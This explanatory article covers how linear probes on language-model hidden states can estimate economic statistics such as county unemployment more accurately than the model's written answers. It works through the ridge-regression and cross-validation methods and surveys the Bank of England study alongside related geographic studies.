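# Can the hidden states of language models reveal statistics that the models do not state?

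## What are hidden states, and how is a number read out of them?

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. It does this in many intermediate steps, each of which produces long lists of numbers. Researchers call these lists hidden states, or sometimes activations or embeddings. Anyone with a copy of the model can save these lists and, without changing the language model, fit a small statistical model, called a probe, that predicts some quantity from them. The quantity might be the year a song came out, the latitude of a town, or an economic statistic.

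Given the prompt "The unemployment rate in Orange County, California in 2019 was", a language model continues the sentence, and the figure it writes is its text output. A probe instead calculates a figure from the hidden state at the word "was", without using the continuation. For example, the model might write 3.1 per cent and the probe might give 3.5 per cent (both numbers are invented). The true annual average was 2.8 per cent, according to the California Employment Development Department's *County Unemployment Rates* (2024).

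The prompt follows a template from *Revealing economic facts*, in which Bank of England researchers Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) applied it to thousands of counties, regions and firms. Their probes usually ranked these more accurately than the text outputs did, although the two did about equally well on county unemployment. This section first explains how one prompt can yield two different numbers.

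### From the prompt to the hidden state

The model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token has an identifying number, which the model uses to look up a starting vector (a list of numbers). A token's starting vector is the same whatever the surrounding text.

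The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and further calculations transform the result. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with the word "bat". Its vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the layer outputs for that token.

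Buckmann and colleagues based their main results on Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta. It has 32 layers, and each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers, so the word "was" in the Orange County prompt has 32 hidden states, or 131,072 numbers in all. None of these numbers is labelled with what it represents. Any information about unemployment may well be spread over many positions in a hidden state, so a probe weighs all 4,096 numbers together.

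The hidden state is read at "was", the last token, because only that token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt: the statistic, the place and the year. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the vector for an earlier token such as "Orange" cannot contain anything about the words that follow it. The last token is also the one from which the model predicts what comes next. Other studies choose other positions to suit their question. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), which deals with number sequences, reads the 27th token for the step between terms and the 57th for the last number in the sequence. The step remained easy to recover at every layer, while the last number became harder to recover in later layers.

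To produce a written answer, the model passes the last token's vector from the last layer through a final linear layer, which computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token, such as the most probable one, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. The model therefore writes "3.1" one token at a time, and each token comes from a fixed vocabulary.

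Buckmann and colleagues placed their probe at layer 25, seven layers before the end, because probes did best there on average. The choice of layer made little difference, except that layer 5, the earliest they tried, did worse. They also tried a generic prompt that named the place or firm but not the statistic. This gave weaker results for the regional data and about equal results for most of the US firm variables. Probing requires access to a model's internals, which, as far as they knew, no leading commercial provider offered, so they used only open models.

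### Fitting the probe

The probe is a linear regression. Write **h** for the hidden state of one entity (a county, region or firm), and *y* for the true value of its statistic, which serves as the label. The probe's estimate is

*ŷ* = *b* + **w**·**h** = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆

where the weights **w** and the constant *b* are the same for every entity. Fitting the probe means finding values for them that work well on entities whose labels are known. Ridge regression, the variant that Buckmann and colleagues used, chooses **w** and *b* to minimise

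Σ(*y* − *b* − **w**·**h**)² + *λ*‖**w**‖²

The first term adds up the squared errors on the training entities. The second term is a penalty, in which ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights and *λ* determines how heavily that sum counts.

The regression includes a penalty because it has 4,096 weights but only about 2,500 counties to train on at any one time, out of 3,142 in the dataset of US counties. With more weights than training counties, a regression without a penalty can generally reproduce every training value exactly in infinitely many ways, most of which are useless for a county outside the training set. The penalty favours solutions with small weights.

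One dimension is enough to see it at work. Imagine three counties with unemployment rates of 2.0, 3.8 and 6.2 per cent, and a hidden state that consists of a single number. The mean rate is 4.0, so the centred targets are −2, −0.2 and 2.2. Let the centred activations be −1, 0 and 1. Centring takes care of *b*, and what remains is to choose *w* so as to minimise

(−2 + *w*)² + (−0.2)² + (2.2 − *w*)² + *λw*²

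Setting the derivative to zero gives *w* = Σ*hy* / (Σ*h*² + *λ*). The numerator is (−1)(−2) + (0)(−0.2) + (1)(2.2) = 4.2, and Σ*h*² is 2, so *w* = 4.2/(2 + *λ*). Without a penalty, the weight is 2.1 and the fitted rates are 1.9, 4.0 and 6.1, very close to the true rates. With *λ* = 2, the weight falls to 1.05 and the fitted rates move towards the mean, to 2.95, 4.0 and 5.05.

On these three counties the penalty only makes the fit worse, raising the sum of squared errors from 0.06 to about 2.27. Compared with the unpenalised solution, ridge multiplies the weight by Σ*h*²/(Σ*h*² + *λ*), which is one half here. If the activation had varied much more between counties, so that Σ*h*² was 200, the same penalty would have reduced the weight by only one per cent. With thousands of dimensions, the same shrinkage applies along each independent direction of variation in the hidden states. Ridge keeps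 nearly all the weight in directions where counties differ strongly and removes most of it where they hardly differ. This is useful because exploiting a chance match with the labels in those low-variation directions would require a huge weight.

The choice of *λ* varies between studies. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a study of how models represent written numerals, fixes it at 1. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* uses no penalty, although it has only 4,500 training examples for 4,096 weights. Researchers also often transform the target before fitting. The probe in the numerals study predicts the base-2 logarithm of a number. Buckmann and colleagues leave the unemployment rate untransformed but take logarithms of skewed quantities such as population, because otherwise a few giant counties would dominate the squared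 errors.

### Testing on whole states

A good fit on the training entities is therefore not evidence that the hidden states contain the statistic. The test has to use entities that were not used to choose **w** and *b*. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the entities into five parts, trains on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been predicted once.

When the entities are places, how the data is split into training and test sets matters a good deal. In California's 2019 figures, the unemployment rate was 7.3 per cent in Fresno County, 7.8 in Kern, 9.8 in Tulare and 8.0 in neighbouring Kings. Suppose that Kings is in the test set and the other three are in the training set. A probe that detects only that a county is in the San Joaquin Valley could predict the average of those three, 8.3, and appear accurate. The hidden state of almost any model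 will contain that information, because texts often mention which part of California a county is in.

Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all the regions in a larger unit together when the data is split. When Kings County is in the test set, so is the rest of California, and the probe must rely on what it learned from other states. Buckmann and colleagues held out whole states for US counties (51 groups, counting the District of Columbia), whole countries for the 244 EU regions, and the next larger administrative unit for British and German districts. They did not group their 1,986 US firms. A probe could still learn from Iowa and Ohio that farming counties tend to differ from cities and apply that to California, but it can't simply copy from neighboring counties in the same state.

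### Spearman correlation and R²

The test produces a list of estimates to set beside the true values, and there is more than one way to score the match. R², the coefficient of determination, asks how much of the variation the estimates account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *ȳ* is the mean of the true values. Perfect estimates score 1. Giving every entity the mean scores 0, and on test data a probe can do worse than that and score below 0.

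Spearman correlation compares only the order of two sets of values. It replaces each value with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, this equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an entity's two ranks and *n* is the number of entities. A score of 1 means the orders are the same, −1 means they are exactly reversed, and a score near 0 means there is little or no relation between them.

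The two can disagree sharply. The table sets official rates from the California Employment Development Department beside invented estimates for the same five counties.

| County | Official rate, 2019 (%) | Invented estimate (%) | Official rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 |
| San Diego | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Los Angeles | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Kern | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4 | 4 |
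| Imperial | 20.7 | 9.0 | 5 | 5 |

The estimates rank the five counties correctly except that Orange and San Diego are swapped, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. R² is only 0.37. Almost all of the squared error comes from Imperial County. Its estimate is correctly the highest of the five but is off by nearly 12 points.

Buckmann and colleagues made Spearman correlation their main measure because the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is more sensitive to outliers. Language models sometimes write wildly wrong figures, and units can be misread when a number is extracted from a sentence. They dropped impossible answers, such as an unemployment rate above 50 per cent, but some strange ones remained. They also computed the Pearson correlation and came to the same conclusions. However, Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so a probe that doubled every county's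 unemployment rate would still score 1. A high score is therefore enough to support statements like "Kern has higher unemployment than Orange", but not "Orange has 2.8 per cent unemployment".

### Where probing comes from, and what success means

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they trained simple classifiers on the intermediate layers of image-recognition networks. Language researchers then used the method to find out which grammatical and semantic properties could be recovered from which layers, and Yonatan Belinkov reviewed this work in 2022. According to *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026), Belinkov holds that a successful probe is evidence that information about a property can be recovered from the hidden states,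 but does not establish that the model uses the information when it generates text. Belinkov also asks for controls. A common one is to shuffle the labels among the examples and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe still succeeds on test data, something is wrong with the set-up.

Jackson and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles in the persona of a British or a Chinese academic. A probe on the hidden states at layer 18 distinguished the two nationalities with an accuracy of 0.968, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison of the full texts found no significant difference between the two groups. The prompts had specified the nationality, and attention carries information from the prompt into the tokens that follow, so the probe may have recovered little more than the instruction. Another possibility is that the model represents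 a cultural difference that it does not express. The probe's accuracy is consistent with both explanations, and distinguishing them would require changing the hidden states and checking whether the writing changes too.

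## Do hidden states give better economic and financial figures than the model's own answers?

Economic statistics suit this test because anyone can check both the probe's estimate and the model's text output against official figures. Buckmann and colleagues compared the two on 46 variables. Based on their correlations, rounded to two decimals, the probe ranked places and firms more accurately on 39 variables and the text output on six. The two tied on the remaining variable, average house prices in UK districts.

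### Five datasets, 46 variables

Four of the five datasets describe regions in 2019. The US county figures come from several federal agencies, including the Bureau of Economic Analysis for income and GDP and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for mortgages. The EU figures come from Eurostat and cover regions about the size of a Dutch province. The fifth dataset holds accounts and share prices of US listed firms at the end of 2022, taken from Yahoo Finance, whose free service did not reach back to 2019. Buckmann and colleagues chose years before 2023, when their models' training data end. The models could therefore have seen any of these numbers in training and recalled them exactly.

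| Dataset | Entities | Variables | Groups kept whole in the split | Probe better | Tied | Text better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | 3,142 | 9 | 51 states (with DC) | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| German districts | 401 | 13 | 38 government districts | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| UK districts | 374 | 8 | 12 regions | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| EU regions | 244 | 7 | 27 countries | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| US listed firms | 1,986 | 9 | none | 8 | 0 | 1 |

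The text output and the probe's estimate both came from Llama 3 8B, which was given unfinished sentences like the one in the Orange County example. The probe used the hidden states at layer 25. To choose the penalty λ, the researchers tried 50 values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ and kept the one with the lowest error in a further grouped cross-validation within the training data. They repeated the whole five-fold procedure 25 times with different folds and reported the average, lowest and highest correlations.

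The researchers compared both methods on the same entities. When they discarded an impossible figure written by the model, they also discarded the probe's estimate for that entity. However, the probe was trained on the true values of about four-fifths of the entities, while the model was given none.

### Where the probe does better and where it does worse

The table below gives some of the Spearman correlations, including the tie and all six variables on which the text output had the higher correlation.

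| Variable | Dataset | Probe | Text output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business establishments per 100,000 people | US counties | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Mortgages 90 or more days delinquent | US counties | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GDP per capita | US counties | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Unemployment rate | US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Population | US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Total assets | US firms | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Cost-to-revenue ratio | US firms | 0.60 | −0.03 |
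| Price-to-book ratio | US firms | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| School leavers qualified for university | German districts | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Investment per employee | German districts | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Average house price | UK districts | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Population | UK districts | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GDP per capita | EU regions | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people | EU regions | 0.55 | −0.43 |
| Unemployment rate | EU regions | 0.75 | 0.88 |
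| Life expectancy | EU regions | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.70 is hard to picture. One way to translate it is to ask how often the estimates would put two randomly chosen counties in the right order. If estimates and true values vary together in a roughly bell-shaped way, the share of correctly ordered pairs is

½ + arcsin(2 sin(π*ρ*/6))/π

where *ρ* is the Spearman correlation. For delinquent mortgages this gives about 75 per cent for the probe and 64 per cent for the text output, where tossing a coin would give 50. For business establishments the text output gets 51 per cent of pairs right, which is practically a coin toss, and the probe again gets about 75.

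When asked for hospital beds per 1,000 inhabitants, the model wrote the same number for every German district. Correlation can't be computed for a constant, so Buckmann and colleagues recorded it as zero. The EU regions for which the model wrote high burglary rates tended to have low ones. The probe also did poorly on some statistics: it could barely rank German districts by investment per employee, and its correlation for price-to-book ratios was low, at 0.28.

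For population, the text output was more accurate than the probe in both the US and the UK. The model can often recall these figures, and it wrote the exact population of many US counties, especially the large ones. The probe, a regression on 4,096 activations, is poorly suited to retrieving memorised figures, and its estimates were close to the true values but not exact.

The 25 repeats give a rough idea of how much a score depends on which groups happen to share a fold. Six variables are too close to call because the text output's score lies within the range of the probe's scores or right at its edge: county unemployment, UK house prices, UK income deprivation, UK unemployment, EU population and the EU poverty rate. Among the rest, the probe clearly leads on 35 and the text output on five. The range understates the real uncertainty, since every repeat uses the same regions and firms. With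 the ordinary Pearson correlation, the full count changes only slightly, to 38 for the probe and eight for the text output. The price-to-book result reverses under that measure, 0.14 to 0.12, but both scores are too low to be useful.

Buckmann and colleagues say that the probe's advantage is greatest for less common statistics. Sorting all 46 variables by the text output's score shows how strong this pattern is.

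| Text output's correlation | Variables | Average, text output | Average, probe | Probe better / tied / text better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or higher | 11 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 6 / 1 / 4 |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 11 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 10 / 0 / 1 |
| 0.30 to 0.59 | 15 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 14 / 0 / 1 |
| below 0.30 | 9 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

This is partly a result of sorting the variables by the text output's score, since there is little room to improve on a score of 0.90 and almost any method can beat a score of zero. But the probe's average falls from 0.87 to 0.57 over the first three rows and then hardly falls further, even as the text output's average drops to about zero. For the last nine variables, the written figures contain essentially no information about the ranking, while the hidden states still support a moderately good one.

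The table shows that the probe's lead is large where the model's written answers are bad, but it is less clear whether these are also the rarer statistics. Buckmann and colleagues ordered the variables by how accurately the model wrote them and did not count how often each appears in text. GDP per capita is not an obscure statistic, yet the written answers reached correlations of only 0.42 to 0.50 in all four regional datasets, and the probe's correlations were 0.14 to 0.27 higher. GDP per capita may appear often in text for countries but rarely for counties and districts.

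Across all 46 variables, the hidden states' mean lead over the text outputs is 18 points, but nine variables with useless text outputs account for more than half of that. The median lead is about 12 or 13 points.

### The European exceptions

The probe does much worse than the text output in only two cases, both from the EU data. It trails by 13 points on unemployment and 15 on life expectancy. Unlucky folds do not explain these gaps, because even the probe's best result in 25 repeats was 0.82 for unemployment and 0.79 for life expectancy, below the text output's 0.88 and 0.85.

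Buckmann and colleagues do not explain this result, but the way they split the data may explain it. They divided 27 whole countries into five folds, so the probe was trained on 21 or 22 countries, or roughly 195 regions, and then had to estimate every region in the other five or six. Much of the variation in European unemployment is between countries. In 2019, Greek and Spanish regions had much higher unemployment than Czech or German ones. A model trained on a lot of news can give roughly the Greek national rate for every Greek region, and that alone puts those regions near the top of the ranking, where most of them belong. When Greece is in the test fold, the probe has to infer the Greek level from other countries. If Spain is in the same fold, most of the high-unemployment regions are missing from the training data.

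The spread of the scores is consistent with this explanation. Depending on the fold assignment, the probe's correlation for EU unemployment ranged from 0.52 to 0.82, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 for US counties, where each training set covered about 40 states. The results within single countries are also consistent with it, since the probe ranked districts by unemployment better than the text output did in both Germany (0.83 versus 0.75) and the UK (0.75 versus 0.70).

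Income fits less well. It also differs greatly between European countries, and the researchers held out the same countries, but the probe scored 0.92 against the text output's 0.81 on disposable household income and 0.75 against 0.50 on GDP per capita. So the probe can apparently learn from one set of countries which regions in another set are rich. Life expectancy seems to be an intermediate case. The probe's Pearson correlation is 0.86, which is only 0.05 below the text output's, but its Spearman correlation is 0.70. The probe would produce this combination if it separated the countries with low life expectancy from the rest but misordered the many regions whose life expectancy is nearly equal.

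Splitting the same regions at random, or ranking them within each country, would show whether this explanation is right. If it is, the EU scores are realistic for someone who wants figures for a country that publishes none, but they understate how well the method would work for someone who already has data for some regions of every country.

### Models from 1 to 70 billion parameters

All the results so far come from one model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Small models may simply be bad at writing figures, in which case larger ones would close the gap. To test this, Buckmann and colleagues ran the county and firm experiments on three more models: Llama 3.2 1B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 70B. Because these models have different numbers of layers, they placed the probe at the last layer of each. For Phi, they first compressed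 the hidden states to 25 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the entities vary most, because this generally improved the results. The Llama models did best with all dimensions.

The probe's accuracy rose steadily with model size, and the text output's accuracy also rose, though less regularly. The average gap between them was widest for the small models and was still 16 points for the 8B and 70B models.

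If anything, the set-up favoured the written answers of the largest model. The researchers could not fit the full 70B model on their own hardware, so they took its hidden states from a heavily compressed copy, with fewer than three bits per weight on average. The written answers came from an uncompressed version on a commercial server. Hidden states from the uncompressed version might have widened the gap.

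As with the other averages, a few variables weigh heavily. In the layer-25 results for the 8B model, the probe's mean lead across the 18 county and firm variables is also 16 points, but business establishments and the cost-to-revenue ratio account for over 40 per cent of it. Without those two, the lead would be about 10 points. The comparison by size therefore supports the claim that the gap persists up to 70B, within essentially one model family. It does not show what happens at ten times that size, and the researchers leave the largest open models to future work. They also found the probe ahead on most variables with one further model, Qwen 2.5 32B, even against a version trained to reason before answering.

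### City statistics

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, ran a similar contest on 41 tasks, ranging from air pollution in European cities to taxi trips in New York neighbourhoods. Their main open model was Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Bank of England's. They compared four ways of getting a figure:

- asking the model for it directly;
- fitting a regression to the model's last-layer hidden states, which they averaged over the prompt's tokens, combined with the maximum over the tokens, and reduced to 32 numbers;
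- asking the model which features would help to predict the statistic, having it rate each city on those features from 0 to 10, and fitting a regression to the ratings;
- giving every city the average of the known values.

For the regressions, they tried several kinds of model, from linear regression to random forests, and reported the best.

The hidden states beat the direct answers in 28 of the 29 tasks where Llama's answers were usable. In the other 12 tasks, the answers could be entirely unrelated to the question. The Bank's result was less one-sided, but it used a different measure. Li and colleagues use root mean squared error, the typical size of a miss in the statistic's own units. Answers that are ten times too high score badly on this measure even if they rank the cities perfectly. Guessing the average also beat the direct answers in 27 of the 29 tasks. The regression on hidden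 states learned the right scale from known values, which the direct answers did not have, so beating them proves little.

Guessing the average is a harder baseline to beat. Estimates from the hidden states were less accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 41 tasks, including carbon emissions of cities worldwide and energy use in Chinese cities. They were more accurate on average traffic speed, with an error of 8.10 compared with 10.02, and on the share of residents living within 500 metres of public transport, with an error of 11.09 compared with 14.16. The method therefore found usable information in the hidden states about many city statistics, but not all.

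The comparison with written ratings is more relevant to the difference between hidden states and text. A regression on hidden states had a lower error than a regression on the model's own ratings in 23 of 41 tasks, and a higher error in the other 18. Li and colleagues call this a tie and recommend using the ratings, because this doesn't require access to the model's internals. For example, a model that cannot state what share of a city's residents live near a public transport stop can still rate the city's public transport, and the rating predicts the share fairly well. At least some of the information that a probe extracts is therefore also available from the model's written answers, if researchers ask a different question and fit a regression to the replies.

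Li and colleagues also put the same questions to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model. Its direct answers were more accurate than Llama's hidden states in ten of the 41 tasks. The biggest difference was in average home values in US cities, where GPT-4o's error was 24 and the hidden states' error was 224. A strong model that has memorised a statistic can state it far more accurately than a probe can reconstruct it from a weaker model. Their evidence on model size differs from the Bank's. Hidden states from Llama 3.1 70B predicted calls to New York's 311 service line no better than those from the 8B version. That comparison used a single task with 177 neighbourhoods and reduced each hidden state to 32 numbers, so it is weaker evidence than the Bank's results on 18 variables.

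### Methods that use only the written output

Researchers extracted regional statistics from language models before anyone probed hidden states for them. In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) trained the language model itself on known values (fine-tuning). Each prompt contained a location's coordinates, its address and the ten nearest named places from OpenStreetMap, and the model learned to write a score from 0.0 to 9.9. The map data was essential. With 1,000 training examples for population density, GPT-3.5 reached an *r*² (the square of the Pearson correlation) of 0.73 with the whole prompt and 0.22 with coordinates alone. The same change in prompt reduced Llama 2 7B's *r*² from 0.63 to zero.

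For mean income in US postal areas, again with 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 reached an *r*² of 0.55 (a correlation of about 0.74) and Llama 2 reached 0.43 (about 0.66). Averaging the five nearest training locations gave an *r*² of only 0.22, so the models were not just reproducing nearby training values. The Bank's probe has a Pearson correlation of 0.72 for personal income per head in US counties. The Bank held out whole states and Manvi and colleagues did not, so the tests differ too much for a ranking, but the correlations are similar in size.

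In the Bank's study, the probe learned from labels, but the model that wrote the answers did not. *GeoLLM* shows that a model's written figures can also be good once it has learned from labels. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from this training rather than from the use of hidden states. To settle this, one would need to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on the same counties, with the same states held out, and compare its written figures with the probe's. Buckmann and colleagues did not do this, though their approach takes much less computation than fine-tuning.

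Two later systems give the language model outside data, so they provide weaker evidence about what it has stored. In *GeoSEE*, Han, Ahn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose among sources such as night-time satellite brightness, land cover and distance to the nearest port. A program turned the chosen data into a paragraph about each region, and GPT-4 made an estimate using the paragraphs and scores of other regions for reference. They tested the system on population, the elderly population, higher education and labour-force participation in South Korea, Vietnam, Malawi and Cambodia. With five known values, the average Pearson correlation was 0.66. The correlation was still 0.54 when GPT-4 received only the region's address, and in Vietnam the address alone did better than the full system.

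Without any known values, Han and colleagues report an average score of 0.53, slightly above the 0.49 for night-time brightness alone. They took absolute values here, so a reversed ranking counts as a success. Llama's reversed ranking of European burglaries would have scored 0.43 under that rule.

*GeoReg* (Ahn, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-3.5 to judge whether each of up to 25 map and satellite features should rise or fall with a regional statistic, rather than asking it for the statistic itself. A linear regression trained on three or five regions is then constrained to give the features' coefficients those signs. GPT-3.5 also proposes combinations of features. Averaged over three indicators, the correlation was 0.58, against 0.48 for a plain regression on the same features. The language model contributes general knowledge, such as that areas that are bright at night tend to be densely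 populated. A probe could use the same sort of knowledge about a county to estimate its figure, even if the model does not contain that figure.

### What is missing for newer models

The Bank's four main models all date from 2024, and as of October 2026 no one appears to have published the same comparison on the open models released since. The closest newer work, *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), tests geography rather than economic figures. It fits probes to successive layers of several models, including OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, and recovers locations in Los Angeles more accurately after training that ties text to places.

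Outsiders can test the written answers of the strongest closed models but not their hidden states. In *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026), GPT-5.4 estimated household income for neighbourhoods in three cities from prompts that included data on local amenities and people's movements. It placed the broad rich and poor areas correctly but gave adjoining neighbourhoods similar values even where their incomes differed. So a much newer model can still write figures that are too coarse. Only OpenAI could check whether the model's hidden states distinguish those neighbourhoods any better.

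## Can hidden states fill in missing values when few or no known values exist?

The probes in the main comparison were trained on about four-fifths of the true values. Someone filling in missing values seldom has that many, and may have none for the statistic they need. Buckmann and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which known values were scarce, absent, spread across an incomplete table, or available only for larger areas.

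### Twenty-five known values

Buckmann and colleagues trained probes on increasing numbers of labels, still holding out whole states or countries for testing. For many county and firm variables, accuracy levelled off after a small number of labels. With only 25 labels, the probe was more accurate than the text output on most variables across the five datasets, and its mean Spearman correlation was 5 points higher. With four-fifths of the labels, the mean lead was 18 points.

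It may seem odd that 25 examples can determine 4,096 weights. In fact the ridge solution always has the form

**w** = *α*₁**h**₁ + *α*₂**h**₂ + … + *α*₂₅**h**₂₅

where **h**₁ to **h**₂₅ are the centred hidden states of the labelled counties, so the fit has only 25 numbers to choose. The estimate for a new county is a constant plus the sum of *α*ᵢ(**h**ᵢ·**h**), which means that each labelled county contributes according to how similar its hidden state is to the new one. This works well if the main differences between hidden states go with the statistic, and badly if the statistic depends on fine distinctions. For some variables, Buckmann and colleagues got better results from very small samples by first compressing the hidden states to two principal components, which leaves two weights and a constant to estimate. The compression needs no labels, so they computed it from all the places in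 the dataset.

Computing the hidden states took about a tenth of a second per county on a rented graphics processor that cost less than $0.80 an hour. At that rate, processing all 3,142 counties takes about five minutes and costs less than ten cents.

### Learning from other variables

If hidden states encoded numbers in the same way for every statistic, a model trained to predict county incomes, rents and life expectancy from them could also predict unemployment, even if nobody had published any county unemployment rates. Buckmann and colleagues tested this by training on all the variables of a dataset except one, then predicting the one left out. They put all variables on a common scale and used a small neural network, with layers of 128 and 32 units, in case the shared encoding was too complicated for a linear regression.

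The network did worse than the text output on most variables, and a linear model gave similar results. Models trained on the same statistic from other places were also less accurate than the text output on average, sometimes by a wide margin, even though they can have plenty of data to learn from. For example, a model that predicts American unemployment can be trained on British and European unemployment rates.

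Buckmann and colleagues conclude that the hidden states do not generalise reliably to other variables. One possible reason is that the network has not learned whether a new statistic rises or falls with prosperity. In the county data, income, rent, GDP per head and life expectancy all tend to be higher in prosperous places. A network that has learned to predict high values for those places would wrongly predict high unemployment there too. The prompt names the statistic, so the hidden state differs between "unemployment rate" and "personal income per capita", but eight other variables give the network very few examples from which to learn how a ninth variable's name should change its predictions.

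### The model's own answers as labels

In the second version of the experiment, the figures that the language model wrote for the target variable supply the missing direction. The network trains on these figures, though many are wrong, and on true values for the other variables, as before. Its estimates beat the text output on almost every variable, by 7.2 points on average, even where the text output was already accurate. A linear model did slightly worse.

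So the network's estimates were more accurate than the labels it had learned from. An example with six invented counties shows how this can happen. Each hidden state is a single centred activation, and the regression uses only the activations and the written rates.

| Activation | True rate (%) | Written rate (%) | Fitted rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| −3 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| −1 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 |
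| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.1 |

The written rates put several counties in the wrong order, and their Spearman correlation with the true rates is 0.66. The regression fits only one slope, so it can't reproduce six separate errors. Without a penalty, the slope is Σ*hỹ*/Σ*h*² = 23/70, or about 0.33, where *ỹ* is the written rate. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that sum. The fitted rates, 4.5 + 0.33*h*, are in the right order. They are too close together, because the true slope is 0.5, but spacing doesn't affect a rank correlation.

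The example is generous, since the activation follows the true rate perfectly. More generally, write the language model's figure as *ỹ* = *c* + *dy* + *e*, where *y* is the true value and *e* is an error. A regression of *ỹ* on the hidden state **h** estimates

E[*ỹ*|**h**] = *c* + *d*·E[*y*|**h**] + E[*e*|**h**]

If the errors are unrelated to the hidden state, the last term is zero. The remaining terms give the best estimate of the true value from the hidden state, multiplied by *d* and shifted by *c*, which doesn't change the ranking as long as *d* is positive. Given enough places, a probe trained on poor labels therefore approaches the accuracy of one trained on true labels.

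County GDP per head gives a rough idea of how many places are needed to train a probe on written figures. The written figures have a Pearson correlation of 0.42 with the true ones, and the probe's estimates have a correlation of 0.56. If the errors in the written figures were pure noise, their variance would be 4.7 times that of the true values (1/0.42² − 1). The probe leaves 0.69 of the true variance unexplained (1 − 0.56²). Training on written figures would raise this to about 5.4, so the regression would need roughly eight times as many labels for the same precision. The 3,142 written figures would therefore give about the same precision as 400 true ones, and on many variables the learning curves flatten well before 400 labels.

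The argument fails if *d* is not positive. With Llama's constant answer for German hospital beds, *d* is zero and there is no ranking to recover. With its reversed answers for European burglaries, *d* is negative and a probe would learn the reversed order. More data won't help if the errors can be predicted from the hidden state. For example, if the model overstates the rate for every county in a region known for unemployment, the network learns the effect of that reputation along with the rate.

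The language model also computes every figure it writes from the prompt's hidden states, so a flexible enough network could learn to reproduce those figures, errors included. Limits on the network's training are therefore important. Buckmann and colleagues stopped after 20 passes through the data and switched off a random half of the first layer's units at each training step. They cite Liu and colleagues (2020), who found that deep networks first learn to predict the correct labels and memorise the wrong ones only later.

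The average gain of 7.2 points is larger than the 5 points from 25 true labels, but here the network was also given the true values of all the other statistics for the same places. The first version showed that these values were not enough by themselves, but they may have contributed to the gain. Buckmann and colleagues do not report a run on written figures alone, so the 7.2 points cannot be used to predict the gain for someone who has no data.

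### From a masked cell to an estimate

More often, a researcher has a table in which most cells are full. Imputation methods fill the rest by using the relations between columns, such as the tendency of counties with low incomes to have high unemployment. Buckmann and colleagues tested whether hidden states improve the estimates when they are added as extra columns. For Kern County, California, whose unemployment rate in 2019 was 7.8 per cent, the procedure would run like this:

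1. The researcher deletes the 7.8, along with a random 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the values in one, two or five columns.
2. Llama 3 8B receives a prompt with only the county's name and the year, and the researcher saves the 4,096 numbers at layer 25.
3. Principal component analysis reduces these to 25 numbers, which join Kern's row in the table. With the eight other county statistics, the row now has 33 entries from which to estimate the missing one.
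4. An imputation method learns how unemployment relates to those 33 columns in counties where it is known, and applies the relation to Kern. If some of the other columns also have holes, the method fills them with provisional values, re-estimates each column from the rest in turn, and repeats the cycle.
5. The researcher compares the result with 7.8, and with what the same method gives without the 25 extra columns.

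The researchers used three methods. Two follow the cycle in step 4, one with Bayesian ridge regression and the other with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The third, a low-rank Gaussian copula, transforms the columns so that they follow a joint bell-shaped distribution governed by a few underlying factors. They tested each method with three numbers of columns and three shares of missing values, and ran each of the 27 combinations 25 times.

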